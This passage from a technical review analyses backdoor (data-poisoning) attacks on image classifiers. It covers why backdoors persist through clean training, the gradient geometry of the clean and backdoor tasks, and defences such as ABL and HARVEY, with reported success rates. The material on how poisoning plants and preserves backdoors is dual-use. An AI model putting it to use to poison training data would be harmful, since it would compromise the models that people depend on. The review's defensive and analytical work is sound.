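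The network fails to learn one of the tasks if the weights are badly chosen, and the attacker can't test different values in advance, so the code sets the weights during training. It picks non-negative weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If the two gradients are at right angles, each loss gets a weight proportional to the squared length of the other loss's gradient, and both losses fall at the same rate. In that case, a backdoor gradient three times as long as the clean one gives weights of 0.9 for the clean loss and 0.1 for the backdoor loss. Ordinary training with a 10% poisoning rate has the same weights, which is why a length ratio of 3 was the threshold for learning the backdoor faster at that rate.

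Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the tasks conflicting because they require different labels for inputs that contain the trigger. The tasks require the same labels for all other inputs, so a network can do well on both only if the trigger is rare in ordinary data.

One test of the balancing method used a network that reads two-digit numbers. One trigger made it add the digits and another made it multiply them. Clean accuracy was 95.76% without a backdoor, 94.48% when the three losses had equal fixed weights, and 96.04% when the method set the weights automatically. Automatic weighting also improved both backdoor tasks, so at least some of the apparent conflict came from poor balancing. *Pmeta-TLA* (2026), which describes an attack on speech classifiers, still treats conflict as normal and removes any part of a backdoor gradient that points against the clean-task gradient.

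### How different the tasks are

*Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats a task as a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels. The distance between two tasks is the largest difference in average score that any scoring function with values between 0 and 1 can produce between them. It is 0 for identical tasks and 1 for completely different ones. The backdoor distance compares the clean task with a version that also includes stamped inputs and their false labels. Tang and colleagues then adjust this distance for the amount of poison, so that its maximum is about 1.

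On CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images from a single class, four of the five existing attacks tested scored at least 0.98. The main reason is that images stamped with a trigger hardly ever occur in ordinary data. Images with the BadNets trigger were estimated to be about 400 times less likely than the originals.

The fifth attack, which trains the network to process stamped images much like clean ones, scored 0.67 and succeeded 83% of the time, compared with almost 100% for BadNets. Tang and colleagues suggest that making the tasks more similar may make the trigger harder to learn. But their own attack, which repeatedly adjusts the trigger until a small separate network can easily tell stamped images from unstamped ones, scored only 0.37 and succeeded 99.85% of the time. A backdoor task can be fairly similar to the clean task and still be easy to learn, as long as the trigger is easy to detect.

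This distance describes inputs and labels, not weights. Two tasks could be far apart by this measure and still depend on the same neurons.

### A fast stage and a slow stage

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, look at the weights directly. They treat training on poisoned data as continual learning, in which a network learns several tasks one after another. In their account, the network learns the backdoor task within about ten epochs and then gradually learns the clean task. The usual problem in continual learning is that a network forgets the first task while it learns the second, so they ask why the network doesn't forget the backdoor task.

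A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 poisoned with BadNets had an attack success rate of 1.00 and a clean accuracy of 0.71 at epoch 10. Clean accuracy rose to 0.94 by epoch 100. The network learned both tasks from the start and finished learning the backdoor first. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.10, so the network had made almost three quarters of its eventual progress on the clean task by epoch 10. Describing the learning as "two stages" therefore exaggerates the separation. The stages were more distinct in a network with softplus, a smooth activation function, which had an attack success rate of 0.99 and a clean accuracy of only 0.22 at epoch 10.

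In ordinary training, the poisoned examples appear in every epoch and can undo any damage that clean examples do to the backdoor. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained a network for ten epochs on the poisoned dataset and then for 100 epochs on only clean data.

| Training | Attack success, first stage | Clean accuracy, first stage | Attack success, end | Clean accuracy, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
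| Joint | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Sequential | 1.00 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The backdoor survived 100 epochs of training without poisoned examples, which is strong evidence that it persists, at least for BadNets. This result is weaker evidence for the two-stage account. The first stage must have included clean images, because a network trained only on stamped images labelled "airplane" could not have reached a clean accuracy of 0.73. The second stage therefore improved a clean task the network had already partly learned.

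A network can learn the backdoor before or after the clean task. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the two tasks in both orders, again with BadNets on CIFAR-10. When the clean task came first, the network still learned the backdoor quickly, with no significant loss of clean accuracy. When the backdoor came first, it survived 80 epochs of mostly clean training. But they kept 1% of the poisoned examples in that stage, or about 50 images, which is enough for some attacks to succeed, so the experiment by Zhang and colleagues is the better test of persistence.

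Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had also planted a backdoor late in training. When they trained a network on ImageNet from scratch, they added the backdoor loss only after the clean loss had fallen below 2. The finished network gave the attacker's label to 99% of images stamped with the trigger.

### Why right angles would protect the backdoor

The explanation that Zhang and colleagues offer for this persistence rests on how a network's output responds to its weights. Let f(x, θ) be the output for input x, treated here as a single number, and let ∇f(x, θ) list how fast that output changes as each weight changes. Write θ_b for the weights after the backdoor stage and θ_c for the weights after the clean stage. If the output is a linear function of the weights between those two points, then

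f(x, θ_c) = f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b)·(θ_c − θ_b)

They define orthogonality as the case where ∇f(x, θ_b) is at right angles to θ_c − θ_b for every poisoned example x. The last term is then zero, so clean training does not change the response to any poisoned example.

This result follows almost directly from its assumptions. The formula contains one term through which clean training could change the output, and orthogonality sets that term to zero. How well the result applies to trained networks depends on how closely they meet the two assumptions. The linear formula is accurate for very wide networks whose weights barely change. In the sequential experiment, the weights changed enough to raise clean accuracy from 0.73 to 0.91, and Zhang and colleagues did not check how well the formula predicted the outputs afterwards.

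Orthogonality also has to hold for whole stamped images, including the objects in them, and not only for the trigger. In the earlier example, the clean points are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the stamped point is (−1, 2), and the weights are (1, 1). Clean training changes only the first weight, so it never affects the response to the trigger itself, (0, 2). But the stamped point also contains the original input, so its output depends on both weights. That output is −1 + 2 = 1 at first. If clean training raises the first weight to 3, the output becomes −3 + 2 = −1, and the backdoor is gone even though the weight that detects the trigger has not changed.

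Zhang and colleagues also derive a bound for ordinary gradient descent, where the gradients need not be exactly orthogonal. Let R₁ be the average squared error on poisoned examples after the backdoor stage, R₂ the same error after the clean stage, and Δ the change that clean training makes to the output for a poisoned example. Because (u + v)² is never more than 2u² + 2v²,

R₂ ≤ 2R₁ + 2·(average of Δ²)

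R₁ is small because the network has already learned the backdoor. For the other term, they show that

average of Δ² ≤ (1/n)·‖K⁻¹‖²·‖r‖²·‖G‖²

The parts of this bound are:

- n, the number of poisoned examples.
- K, a table of the dot products between the output gradients of every pair of clean examples. ‖K⁻¹‖ is large when some of these gradients are nearly redundant, because fitting their labels may then take large changes to the weights.
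- r, the list of gaps between the clean labels and the network's outputs at the start of the clean stage. ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared gaps, a measure of how much the network still has to learn.
- G, a table of the dot products between each clean gradient and each poisoned one. ‖G‖² is the sum of their squares, and it is zero if all the pairs are at right angles.

The bound is exact for one clean and one poisoned example whose gradients have the same length. If the clean output has to change by r, the poisoned output changes by r times the cosine of the angle between the gradients.

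The published derivation is flawed because it assumes that the clean gradients form an invertible matrix, which requires exactly as many clean examples as weights. The clean gradients would then cover every direction in weight space, and no poisoned gradient could be at right angles to all of them. The flaw can be fixed because the standard solution for a linear model with more weights than examples leads to the same bound.

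The bound is also a poor predictor of when a backdoor will disappear. Zhang and colleagues infer that a large overlap between the gradients erases the backdoor, but an upper limit on the error can be high while the error itself stays low. Because the bound uses squares, it also counts every change in the response to the trigger as harmful, including changes that strengthen the backdoor.

### The measured angles

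Zhang and colleagues measured orthogonality by averaging the gradient of the loss over 1,024 clean images and, separately, over 1,024 stamped images, then calculating the angle between the two averages. They did this for 13 attacks on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, and for a network trained without poison. They treat an angle of about 70° as orthogonal, a rule from earlier work on forgetting in wide networks. The linearity score, which has a maximum of 1, measures how closely the neurons most involved in the backdoor follow a straight-line relationship.

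| Attack | Angle, epoch 10 | Angle, epoch 100 | Linearity, epoch 100 | Attack success, epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 72.4° | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Trojan | 67.5° | 75.2° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dynamic | 67.6° | 73.8° | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Lira (learned faint noise) | 62.4° | 72.8° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blend | 60.8° | 72.6° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SIG | 59.2° | 72.2° | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Input-aware | 60.6° | 70.7° | 0.99 | 0.99 |
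| Invisible (learned faint noise) | 62.4° | 70.0° | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| WaNet | 62.3° | 65.4° | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| DFST | 58.9° | 64.5° | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Instagram filter | 63.5° | 62.4° | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Reflection | 54.5° | 61.0° | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Composite | 40.0° | 43.0° | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| No attack | 31.1° | 42.3° | 0.47 | – |

At 70° apart, the two tasks' gradients are far more aligned than unrelated directions would be. The cosine of 70° is 0.34, so in the example with one clean and one poisoned gradient, clean training would change the response to the trigger by about a third as much as it changes the clean output. Two random directions in a space of ten million weights typically have a cosine of about 0.0003, which puts them within a few hundredths of a degree of 90°.

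Even by the 70° rule, only one of the 13 attacks, BadNets, qualified at epoch 10, when the slow stage is supposed to begin and the backdoor should need the most protection. Eight qualified at epoch 100.

The measurement also differs from the definition, which compares the output gradient of each poisoned example with the total change in the weights during clean training. The measurement instead compares two average loss gradients at a single moment, and averages can be nearly orthogonal even when many of the individual gradients are not.

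All the angles are below 90°, so a small step that reduces the clean loss also reduces the poisoned loss slightly. This is the opposite of the conflict that *Pmeta-TLA* sets out to remove. One likely reason is that once a network classifies both groups correctly, it can lower both losses just by becoming more confident.

Backdoors also work well at much smaller angles. The softplus network had an angle of 38° at epoch 10 and 47° at epoch 100, and its attack success rate was 1.00 at the end. In small convolutional networks, the final angle was 60° with four convolutional layers, 69° with six and 76° with eight, and the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in all three. A network can therefore learn both tasks without nearly orthogonal gradients. However, these networks kept training on poisoned examples, so the results don't show how well a backdoor at a small angle would survive clean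 training alone.

The angle is better interpreted as a measure of how much the backdoor task reuses features of the clean task. The composite attack, whose trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, had an angle of 43°, about the same as the unpoisoned network. When Zhang and colleagues trained triggers to work only on images of one class, so that the network had to recognise both the trigger and the object, the angles were between 47° and 53°. Those attacks still succeeded 89% to 96% of the time.

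Most of the angles grew during training, but the angle for the unpoisoned network grew too. *Simplifying Multi-Task Architectures Through Task-Specific Normalization* (2025) reports that gradient conflict also falls over time in ordinary networks that learn several vision tasks at once, and that less conflict does not guarantee better results.

Researchers also disagree about what orthogonality implies. *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL* (2026) found that the gradients for two skills of a language model were nearly orthogonal, whereas gradients for the same skill were at small angles. It concludes that the skills compete, because a combined update is a compromise between two directions. Zhang and colleagues conclude from similar geometry that the tasks do not interfere. Both can be right, because an orthogonal update does not undo the other task, but a combined step of fixed length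 makes less progress on each task than a step of the same length for that task alone.

### Linear regions

The second property in the account is linearity, the idea that one flat boundary captures the network's response to the trigger. This idea builds on an argument in *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2022), which presented a defence called NONE.

If a trigger replaces certain pixels with fixed values, all stamped images have the same values at those pixels. For example, if each input has only three numbers and the trigger sets the third to z, every stamped input lies on one plane. Wang and colleagues prove that if an attack always works and no other pattern triggers it, the inputs that activate the backdoor form exactly one such flat region.

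The paper calls this region a hyperplane, but a hyperplane has only one dimension fewer than the whole space. A 3-by-3 colour patch fixes 27 of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, so its region has 3,045 dimensions, not the 3,071 of a hyperplane. The theorem follows mostly from how a patch works, and it does not apply to warps, changes of style or blended overlays, where no pixel takes a fixed value. Real networks also tend to respond to slightly altered triggers, which the theorem rules out.

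If the trigger pushes a ReLU neuron's input well above zero for every stamped image, the neuron passes that input through unchanged, so it is linear on these images. A layer of such neurons is also linear on them and can produce a flat boundary.

Wang and colleagues checked this on a ResNet-18, using a training method that confines the backdoor to chosen neurons. Only stamped images pushed these neurons into the positive range. This shows how backdoor neurons can behave, but ordinary poisoning may not produce a separate group of them, as this training method was designed to do.

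NONE finds neurons whose activations are almost always positive, resets them, and discards the training examples that activate them abnormally. On average, the attack success rate was about 55 times lower than without a defence. But since NONE resets neurons and also removes data, the result doesn't prove that linearity caused the backdoor.

For their linearity score, Zhang and colleagues selected the 3% of neurons that contributed most on poisoned images. They added random noise to the inputs of these neurons and measured how well a linear regression predicted the changes in the outputs. Patches and overlays mostly scored close to 1, while style changes, warps and the composite trigger scored between 0.68 and 0.82. Selecting these neurons probably raises the scores, because strongly active ReLU neurons respond linearly to small changes, whatever they detect. Networks with softplus and another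 smooth activation function scored 0.99 and 0.98, which fits this explanation because both functions are almost straight for large inputs. The score is therefore evidence that triggers cause strong activations, but not that a single hyperplane separates stamped images from clean ones.

Wang and colleagues also describe an attack in which the target label depends on the image's original class. The network has to recognise the object before it can choose the false label, so the backdoor task depends on the clean task. They report that networks learn this backdoor more slowly when the poisoning rate is low. This attack does not fit a two-stage account in which the network learns the backdoor first and keeps it separate from the clean task.

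### Removing a backdoor as forgetting

If clean training doesn't make a network forget the backdoor, the same theory should help identify what would. Zhu and colleagues measure forgetting as the sum of the squared changes in a network's outputs on an old task after it learns a new one. They treat removing the backdoor as a third task, after the clean task and the backdoor task. Removal is complete when, on both clean and stamped inputs, the network gives the same outputs as one that never learned the backdoor.

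Using the same linear formula as Zhang and colleagues, they conclude that the removal update must run directly opposite to the backdoor update and at right angles to the clean one. Reversing the backdoor update would work, since it restores the old weights, but it isn't necessary because any other update with the same effect on the outputs would also work.

Both conditions can hold only if the backdoor and clean updates are orthogonal. Otherwise, reversing the backdoor update also affects the clean task. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks are often not strictly orthogonal, and they expect removing the backdoor to reduce clean accuracy more when the tasks overlap more.

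Their results support this only in part. On CIFAR-10, one version of their removal method lowered average clean accuracy from 89.9% to 85.6%. The loss was 1.9 percentage points for BadNets, 4.0 for Reflection and 10.5 for SIG, but only 0.7 for WaNet. Zhang and colleagues had measured a larger angle for SIG (72°) than for WaNet (65°), which would predict a smaller loss for SIG. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Zhu and colleagues used settings for SIG that put more emphasis on removing the backdoor and less on preserving clean accuracy.

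Attempts to restore a backdoor give clearer evidence that the weights retain it. An existing defence lowered the BadNets success rate to 3.0%. Fine-tuning on five poisoned images and a few clean ones then raised it to 96.9%, whereas the same fine-tuning had little effect on networks that had never had a backdoor. The defence had suppressed the response to the trigger without erasing everything the network had learned about it.

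### Does the backdoor cost clean accuracy?

If the tasks interfere, the network should do worse on clean images than it would without the backdoor. A fair test has to keep everything else the same, especially data augmentation, which often improves accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than the drop being measured.

The drop of almost four percentage points that Li, Koren and colleagues found for BadNets is hard to interpret. They trained their poisoned networks without augmentation, so the comparison is fair only if they trained the unpoisoned network without it too. The poisoned training set also contained 10% fewer clean images.

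Zhang and colleagues found much smaller differences. Their unpoisoned ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 93.76% on CIFAR-10, and ten of the 14 poisoned networks fell short of that by at most 0.7 percentage points. The largest drops were 3.3 points for the input-aware attack, 1.7 for WaNet and 1.3 for the composite attack. However, each attack used its own original training procedure. One poisoned network scored 0.8 points higher than the unpoisoned one, which suggests that differences in procedure can change accuracy by about as much as most of the drops.

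WaNet's original training procedure, which includes extra warped images, gave a clean accuracy of 92.05%. When Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of warp at a 10% poisoning rate without that procedure, clean accuracy was 93.38%. Most of the loss in clean accuracy that seemed to come from the backdoor therefore came from the training procedure.

With the patch trigger, clean accuracy was 93.87% at a poisoning rate of 1%, 93.65% at 10% and 93.22% at 50%. The small decline at 50% may not come from interference between the two tasks, because only half of the training images were still clean and correctly labelled.

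Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov avoided this loss of clean data when they trained an ImageNet model from scratch, because their code added stamped copies of images instead of replacing the originals. Clean accuracy was 65.3% with and without the backdoor. When they fine-tuned a pretrained network, clean accuracy stayed at 69.1% with a nine-pixel trigger but fell to 68.9% with a single-pixel trigger and 68.7% with a physical object as the trigger. These differences are small enough to come from chance variation between training runs.

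Accuracy on the main task also fell only slightly when the backdoor task was much harder. In another experiment, the main task was to count the faces in a photograph, and a single-pixel trigger switched the network to identifying four particular people. The network learned to identify them with 62% accuracy, while its accuracy at counting faces fell from 87.3% to 86.9%.

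## Training methods that test the speed difference

If a network learns the backdoor task earlier than the clean task and keeps the two mostly separate, anyone who controls its training should be able to remove one and leave the other intact. Several defences try to do this, so they also test the dual-task view. They add to the evidence from learning curves, which only show how the two losses change, because interfering with one task allows experimenters to measure the effect on both.

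The defender in these studies controls the whole training process but does not know whether the data are poisoned, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. The experimenters do know, so they can check how many poisoned images a method finds.

### A floor under the loss

Li and colleagues based their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), on the learning curves they had measured. For the first 20 of 100 epochs, ABL replaces each image's loss ℓ with

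sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ

where the sign is +1 if ℓ is above γ and −1 if it is below. They set γ to 0.5, and it acts as a floor.

For example, suppose a stamped image of a frog is labelled "airplane". At first the network gives "airplane" a probability of 0.10, so the loss is 2.30. This is above the floor of 0.5, so training lowers it as usual. A few steps later the probability is 0.55 and the loss is 0.60, still above the floor. If the next step raises the probability to 0.70, the loss drops to 0.36, which is below the floor. The sign is then negative, so the image contributes −0.36 to the total, and training can lower that number only by making the loss larger. The following step pushes the probability back towards 0.61, where the loss is 0.5.

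The same rule applies to clean and poisoned images. Li and colleagues argue that it separates them because the loss on poisoned images falls fast enough to drop below the floor. The floor also keeps the loss on clean images from settling near zero, where it would overlap with the loss on poisoned ones.

At the end of epoch 20, ABL isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. The network then trains normally on the full dataset for 60 epochs to improve its clean accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, training minimises

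(average loss on the other 49,500 images) − (average loss on the 500 isolated images)

The minus sign turns gradient descent into gradient ascent for the isolated images, so the network unlearns their labels.

At a poisoning rate of 10%, about 4,500 poisoned images remain among the other 49,500, and training on them reinforces the backdoor. But the formula averages the isolated images and the rest separately, so each isolated image counts 99 times as much as any of the others. If all 500 are poisoned, and stamped images all affect the weights in similar ways, gradient ascent on the isolated images outweighs training on the remaining poisoned ones by about 11 to 1.

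### What ABL removes and what it leaves

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, ABL cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%. It cut the average from 99.38% to 7.27% for five attacks on a dataset of German traffic signs, and from 99.63% to 6.00% for four attacks on a subset of ImageNet.

The unlearning step gives the clearest evidence for a shared backdoor rule. With BadNets, raising the loss on 500 images cut the success rate on new stamped images from 100% to 3.04%. Discarding the 500 images and retraining from scratch left the rate at 100%, because thousands of other poisoned images remained in the data. Shuffling the labels of the 500 left it at 99.98%. If the network had stored each poisoned image separately, unlearning 500 of them would have had little effect on its response to new ones.

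The network lost the backdoor without ceasing to predict "airplane" altogether. Clean accuracy was 86.11% after ABL and 85.43% without it, whereas never predicting "airplane" would have lowered it by close to ten percentage points, since a tenth of the test images are airplanes.

The small gain in clean accuracy probably comes from data augmentation rather than from removing the backdoor. Li and colleagues used augmentation in ABL's middle 60 epochs but not when they trained the undefended networks. When Zhao and Wressnegger tested ABL against BadNets on the same kind of network, clean accuracy was 89.80% without the defense and 82.72% with it.

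ABL reduced clean accuracy most on the clean-label attack by Turner and colleagues. On a ResNet-18, it cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.84%, but clean accuracy fell from 94.25% to 79.39%. The isolated images in that attack do show airplanes, so gradient ascent on them also teaches the network not to recognise airplanes. That can't explain the whole drop of almost 15 points, but it shows why the two tasks are harder to separate when their labels agree.

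Li and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 don't support their claim that stronger attacks are easier to disrupt because networks learn them faster. ABL cut the success rates of SIG, FC and LBA, the three attacks that the network learned more slowly, to below 0.1%. Two of the six faster attacks, Blend and Dynamic, still had success rates of 16.23% and 18.46%. The composite attack kept the highest rate, 29.81%.

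ABL can work even when far more images are poisoned than it isolates. When half of CIFAR-10 was poisoned and ABL isolated only 1% of the dataset, it cut attack success rates from 100% to 4.98% for BadNets, 16.11% for Trojan, 25.74% for Dynamic and 27.28% for Blend. At 70% poisoning, BadNets stayed at 5.02%, but Blend rose to 62.28% and Dynamic to 69.36%. This decline in protection is consistent with the weights in the formula, where the ascent outweighs the remaining poisoned images by about 2 to 1 at 50% poisoning but only 1.4 to 1 at 70%.

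### Isolation without the floor

When γ is 0, the sign is always positive, so the first 20 epochs are ordinary training and serve as the control condition for the speed difference. In this condition, Li and colleagues found that 130 of the 500 isolated CIFAR-10 images (26%) were poisoned, compared with all 500 when γ was 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5.

By epoch 20, an image learned in epoch 2 and another learned in epoch 15 can both have a loss near zero. There are also nine times as many clean images as poisoned ones, so the 370 clean images in the isolated set are less than 1% of all the clean images. The average losses of clean and poisoned images can therefore differ greatly even though the isolated set includes some clean images.

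On average, the raw speed difference exists, but by epoch 20 it is too weak to identify individual poisoned images on CIFAR-10. Training with the floor makes the difference last, which allows the perfect isolation. Because the difference lasts, the timing of the isolation hardly matters. When Li and colleagues isolated images after 10, 20, 30 or 40 epochs, the final success rate of BadNets was between 1.12% and 4.05%. Flooding, an existing technique against overfitting that also keeps the loss from falling below a set level, worked about as well in most of their tests.

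### Other ways to use the difference

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, reverse the order in which the network learns the two tasks. They first train most of the network without labels, so that it learns to give different distorted versions of the same photograph similar activations. A stamped frog's activations then end up near those of other frogs, because no label ties it to the airplanes. They freeze these layers and train only the last part of the network on all the labels. The stamped frog, labelled "airplane", now has a high loss, so they keep the labels of the low-loss images, remove the labels from the rest, and train the final network on both groups.

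In this experiment, the poisoned images and their labels were the same as in ordinary training, but they were harder for the network to fit than the clean ones because its features represented objects and not triggers. How easily a network learns poisoned data therefore depends on more than the data itself. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the strong distortions used in the first stage also damage the trigger.

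*Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (2023) tests speed more directly. Its method starts with ten images per class known to be clean and gradually adds low-loss images to this pool. Eventually the remaining high-loss images are a mixture of poisoned images and hard clean ones. The defender then makes a temporary copy of the network, trains it on the whole dataset for one epoch, and measures how far the loss on each image falls. The loss falls much further on the poisoned images, so the defender adds the images with the smallest drop to the clean pool. On CIFAR-10, the defense reduced the average attack success rate from 99.4% to 1.1% and clean accuracy from 94.2% to 93.3%.

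Both groups start this test with a high loss, which makes it fairer than comparing all poisoned images with all clean ones. The test also shows that a network can learn the trigger quickly after it has learned most of the clean task. But the clean images were included because they were hard for the network, so the test provides little evidence about typical clean images.

If triggers are easy, a small network should be able to learn them, and two methods use this idea. In *End-to-End Anti-Backdoor Learning on Images and Time Series*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2024) attach a second classifier to the early layers of the network. After a short warm-up, it ranks images by how quickly their loss has dropped. A drop between the first and second epochs counts four times as much as a drop between the second and third. The main classifier trains on the 80% of images with the smallest drops and on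 a few of the most suspicious images, which it relabels itself. The second classifier is discarded after training.

For each of nine attacks on CIFAR-10, at least 95.2% of the images in the top 1% by size of drop were poisoned. The average attack success rate fell from 98.55% to 5.83%. The difference in speed is also useful outside image classification. When Jiang and colleagues tested three attacks on recordings of spoken digits, heartbeats and hand movements, the average success rates fell from 91–93% to 3–7%.

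The shortcut branch in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* has only two layers between the input and the classifier. In the early epochs, under each of five attacks, this small branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower clean accuracy than the original network. After one epoch with BadNets, it gathered most of the poisoned images into a tight cluster, while the original network often placed them near their true classes. The small branch still learned part of the clean task, and the original network could learn a complicated trigger, so the defence needs extra loss terms to separate the two tasks.

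Deconfounded training also uses two networks. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* explains that the method treats the trigger as a confounder, something that creates a link between image and label unrelated to what the image shows. One network trains on the poisoned data for only a few epochs, so it learns mainly the backdoor. A second network then learns the labels while a penalty keeps its internal features statistically independent of the first network's.

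The results depend on stopping the first network at the right time, usually after three, five or eight epochs. Zhao and Wressnegger found that the method often failed on German traffic signs. It did especially poorly against Blend, which still worked 97.19% of the time on the smaller network. They suggest that the clean task is so easy that the first network learns it almost as soon as it learns the trigger.

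### HARVEY: learning the backdoor on purpose

Zhao and Wressnegger's method, HARVEY, trains a reference network to be good at the backdoor task and bad at the clean one, then treats the images that the network fits well as suspicious. The opposite approach, looking for images that a clean network fits badly, also flags hard clean images. HARVEY avoids this problem because its reference network fits most clean images badly. A strongly backdoored network is also easier to obtain than a clean one, since even a small network can learn a trigger.

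HARVEY measures fit with the reverse cross-entropy loss. Ordinary cross-entropy adds up −q·log p over the classes, where p is the network's probability for a class and q is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. The reverse version adds up −p·log q. Because log 0 is infinite, a tiny number ε replaces the zeros. The recorded label then contributes nothing, since log 1 is 0, and every other class contributes its probability times C, where C = −log ε. The probabilities of the other classes add up to 1 − p, where p is now the probability of the recorded label, so the loss is

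C(1 − p)

It ranges from 0 to C, and HARVEY splits the data at C/2, which is the point where p is 0.5. (Zhao and Wressnegger state that ε is 10⁻⁵ but give a threshold of 4.6052, which is C/2 for 10⁻⁴. If they used both numbers as printed, the split was at a probability of 0.6.)

The method has four stages:

1. **Initial split.** A network trains on all the data for 20 epochs. The half of the images with the lowest loss becomes the suspect set. At a poisoning rate of 10%, this can at most double the share of poisoned images, to 20%.
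2. **Learning the backdoor.** A new reference network trains for 20 rounds. In each round it trains on the suspect set for ten epochs, with a loss floor like ABL's but set at 0.01. It then spends one epoch on gradient ascent on the images in the clean set whose labels it predicts correctly, to unlearn the clean task. HARVEY splits the whole dataset again at C/2, and the better-fitted half of the suspicious images forms the core of the next suspect set. A few images from every class stay in it.
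3. **Rescuing clean images.** By the last round, the network is so biased towards the target class that it also fits most of the real airplanes. The reference network from the first round can still tell many of these from the stamped images, so HARVEY uses it to return clean images to the training set.
4. **Final training.** A fresh network trains for 100 epochs on the images judged clean, and HARVEY discards the rest.

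Zhao and Wressnegger tested this on CIFAR-10 with five network designs. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 94% of the time. With HARVEY, the success rates were:

| Attack | WRN-16-1 | ResNet-18 | VGG11 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.50% | 0.56% | 0.51% | 0.63% | 0.57% |
| Trojan | 1.83% | 0.93% | 0.67% | 0.51% | 0.50% |
| Blend | 0.99% | 0.58% | 1.07% | 0.42% | 0.50% |
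| Clean-label | 0.83% | 0.49% | 0.76% | 0.36% | 0.39% |
| Input-aware | 1.66% | 0.77% | 1.23% | 0.69% | 1.04% |
| WaNet | 0.30% | 1.22% | 2.15% | 0.32% | 1.14% |

The largest loss of clean accuracy in these tests was 2.5 percentage points, for WaNet on VGG11, and most losses were about one point or less. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, no attack succeeded more than 0.48% of the time. When the data contained no poison, HARVEY lowered accuracy by at most 1.3 points across the three datasets.

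Another test used an attacker who knew about HARVEY and altered the dataset to mislead the split. The attack's highest success rate was 2.57%, although clean accuracy fell to between 88.1% and 92.3% on ResNet-18. The test covered only one kind of evasion, so other attackers might do better.

HARVEY's unlearning step matters more than its choice of loss. Without unlearning, clean accuracy on ResNet-18 fell from about 93% to between 80.9% and 88.1% across four attacks, because the final training set lacked many clean images. A reference network that retains part of the clean task fits too many clean images to identify the poisoned ones reliably.

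Replacing the reverse loss with ordinary cross-entropy also lowered clean accuracy, to between 84.1% and 89.9%, but that test is less informative than it appears. Both losses fall steadily as p rises, so they rank images in the same order and can differ only in where the cut-off lies. The cross-entropy test used a cut-off of 5.0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7%, so it counted an image as suspicious even when the network assigned its label a probability of only 1%. A cut-off of 0.69 would have divided the images exactly as a reverse loss of C/2 does. The reverse loss has the advantage of a natural midpoint, so the defender doesn't have to search for a threshold.

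### Where loss-based isolation fails

Triggers that blend into the picture are the hardest for these methods to defend against. Zhao and Wressnegger retested ABL, using the best of six values of γ for each attack. On ResNet-18, WaNet still succeeded 55.81% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 99.92% on traffic signs. Blend succeeded 97.70% of the time on traffic signs, and 99.99% on Tiny-ImageNet with a larger network.

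Li and colleagues suspect that Blend and SIG are hard to isolate because their overlays and stripes resemble natural patterns in clean photographs. This is plausible for Blend but fits SIG less well, because ABL cut SIG's success rate to 0.09% on CIFAR-10.

The speed difference can disappear when few training images are poisoned. Zhao and Wressnegger (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 data poisoned with the BadNets attack. The loss fell clearly faster on poisoned images than on clean ones at a poisoning rate of 10%, but there was no gap at 1%. This agrees with Shen and Sanghavi's earlier finding that a network can learn the clean images first when few are poisoned.

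Yet when Li and colleagues used ABL at 1%, it cut the attack success rate from 99.52% to 3.01% for BadNets and from 99.48% to 8.58% for Blend. The two teams used different networks and training settings, so the speed gap may have existed in only one case. The loss floor may also create a usable gap where ordinary training has none. Measuring the share of poisoned images among those isolated at 1%, with and without the floor, would help decide between these explanations.

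Even when many images are poisoned, clean images that are easy to learn can end up in the isolated set. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* attributes part of ABL's loss of accuracy to these clean images. Against WaNet, ABL reduced attack success to 2.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 93.6% to 84.1% because the network had unlearned clean images along with poisoned ones.

The opposite mistake is to leave poisoned images in the clean set. Jiang and colleagues report that even fewer than five can noticeably raise the attack success rate. Their other results suggest a milder effect. Against the Dynamic attack, their suspect set left out about 280 poisoned images (5.6%) at epoch 10, and the final attack success rate was 12.15%.

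Decoupled training can fail against clean-label attacks, where the stamped airplanes really are airplanes, so features that describe objects make them easy to fit. In Zhao and Wressnegger's test with HARVEY, decoupled training discarded the labels of half the dataset, but that half contained only 50.46% of the poisoned images, about what a random choice would catch. The attack then succeeded 100% of the time. But in their 2024 paper, with the same network and the same share of poisoned airplanes, they reported an attack success rate of 1.47% against the same defence. With differences this large between runs or implementations, a single comparison is weak evidence that one defence is better than another.

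### How exact does the split have to be?

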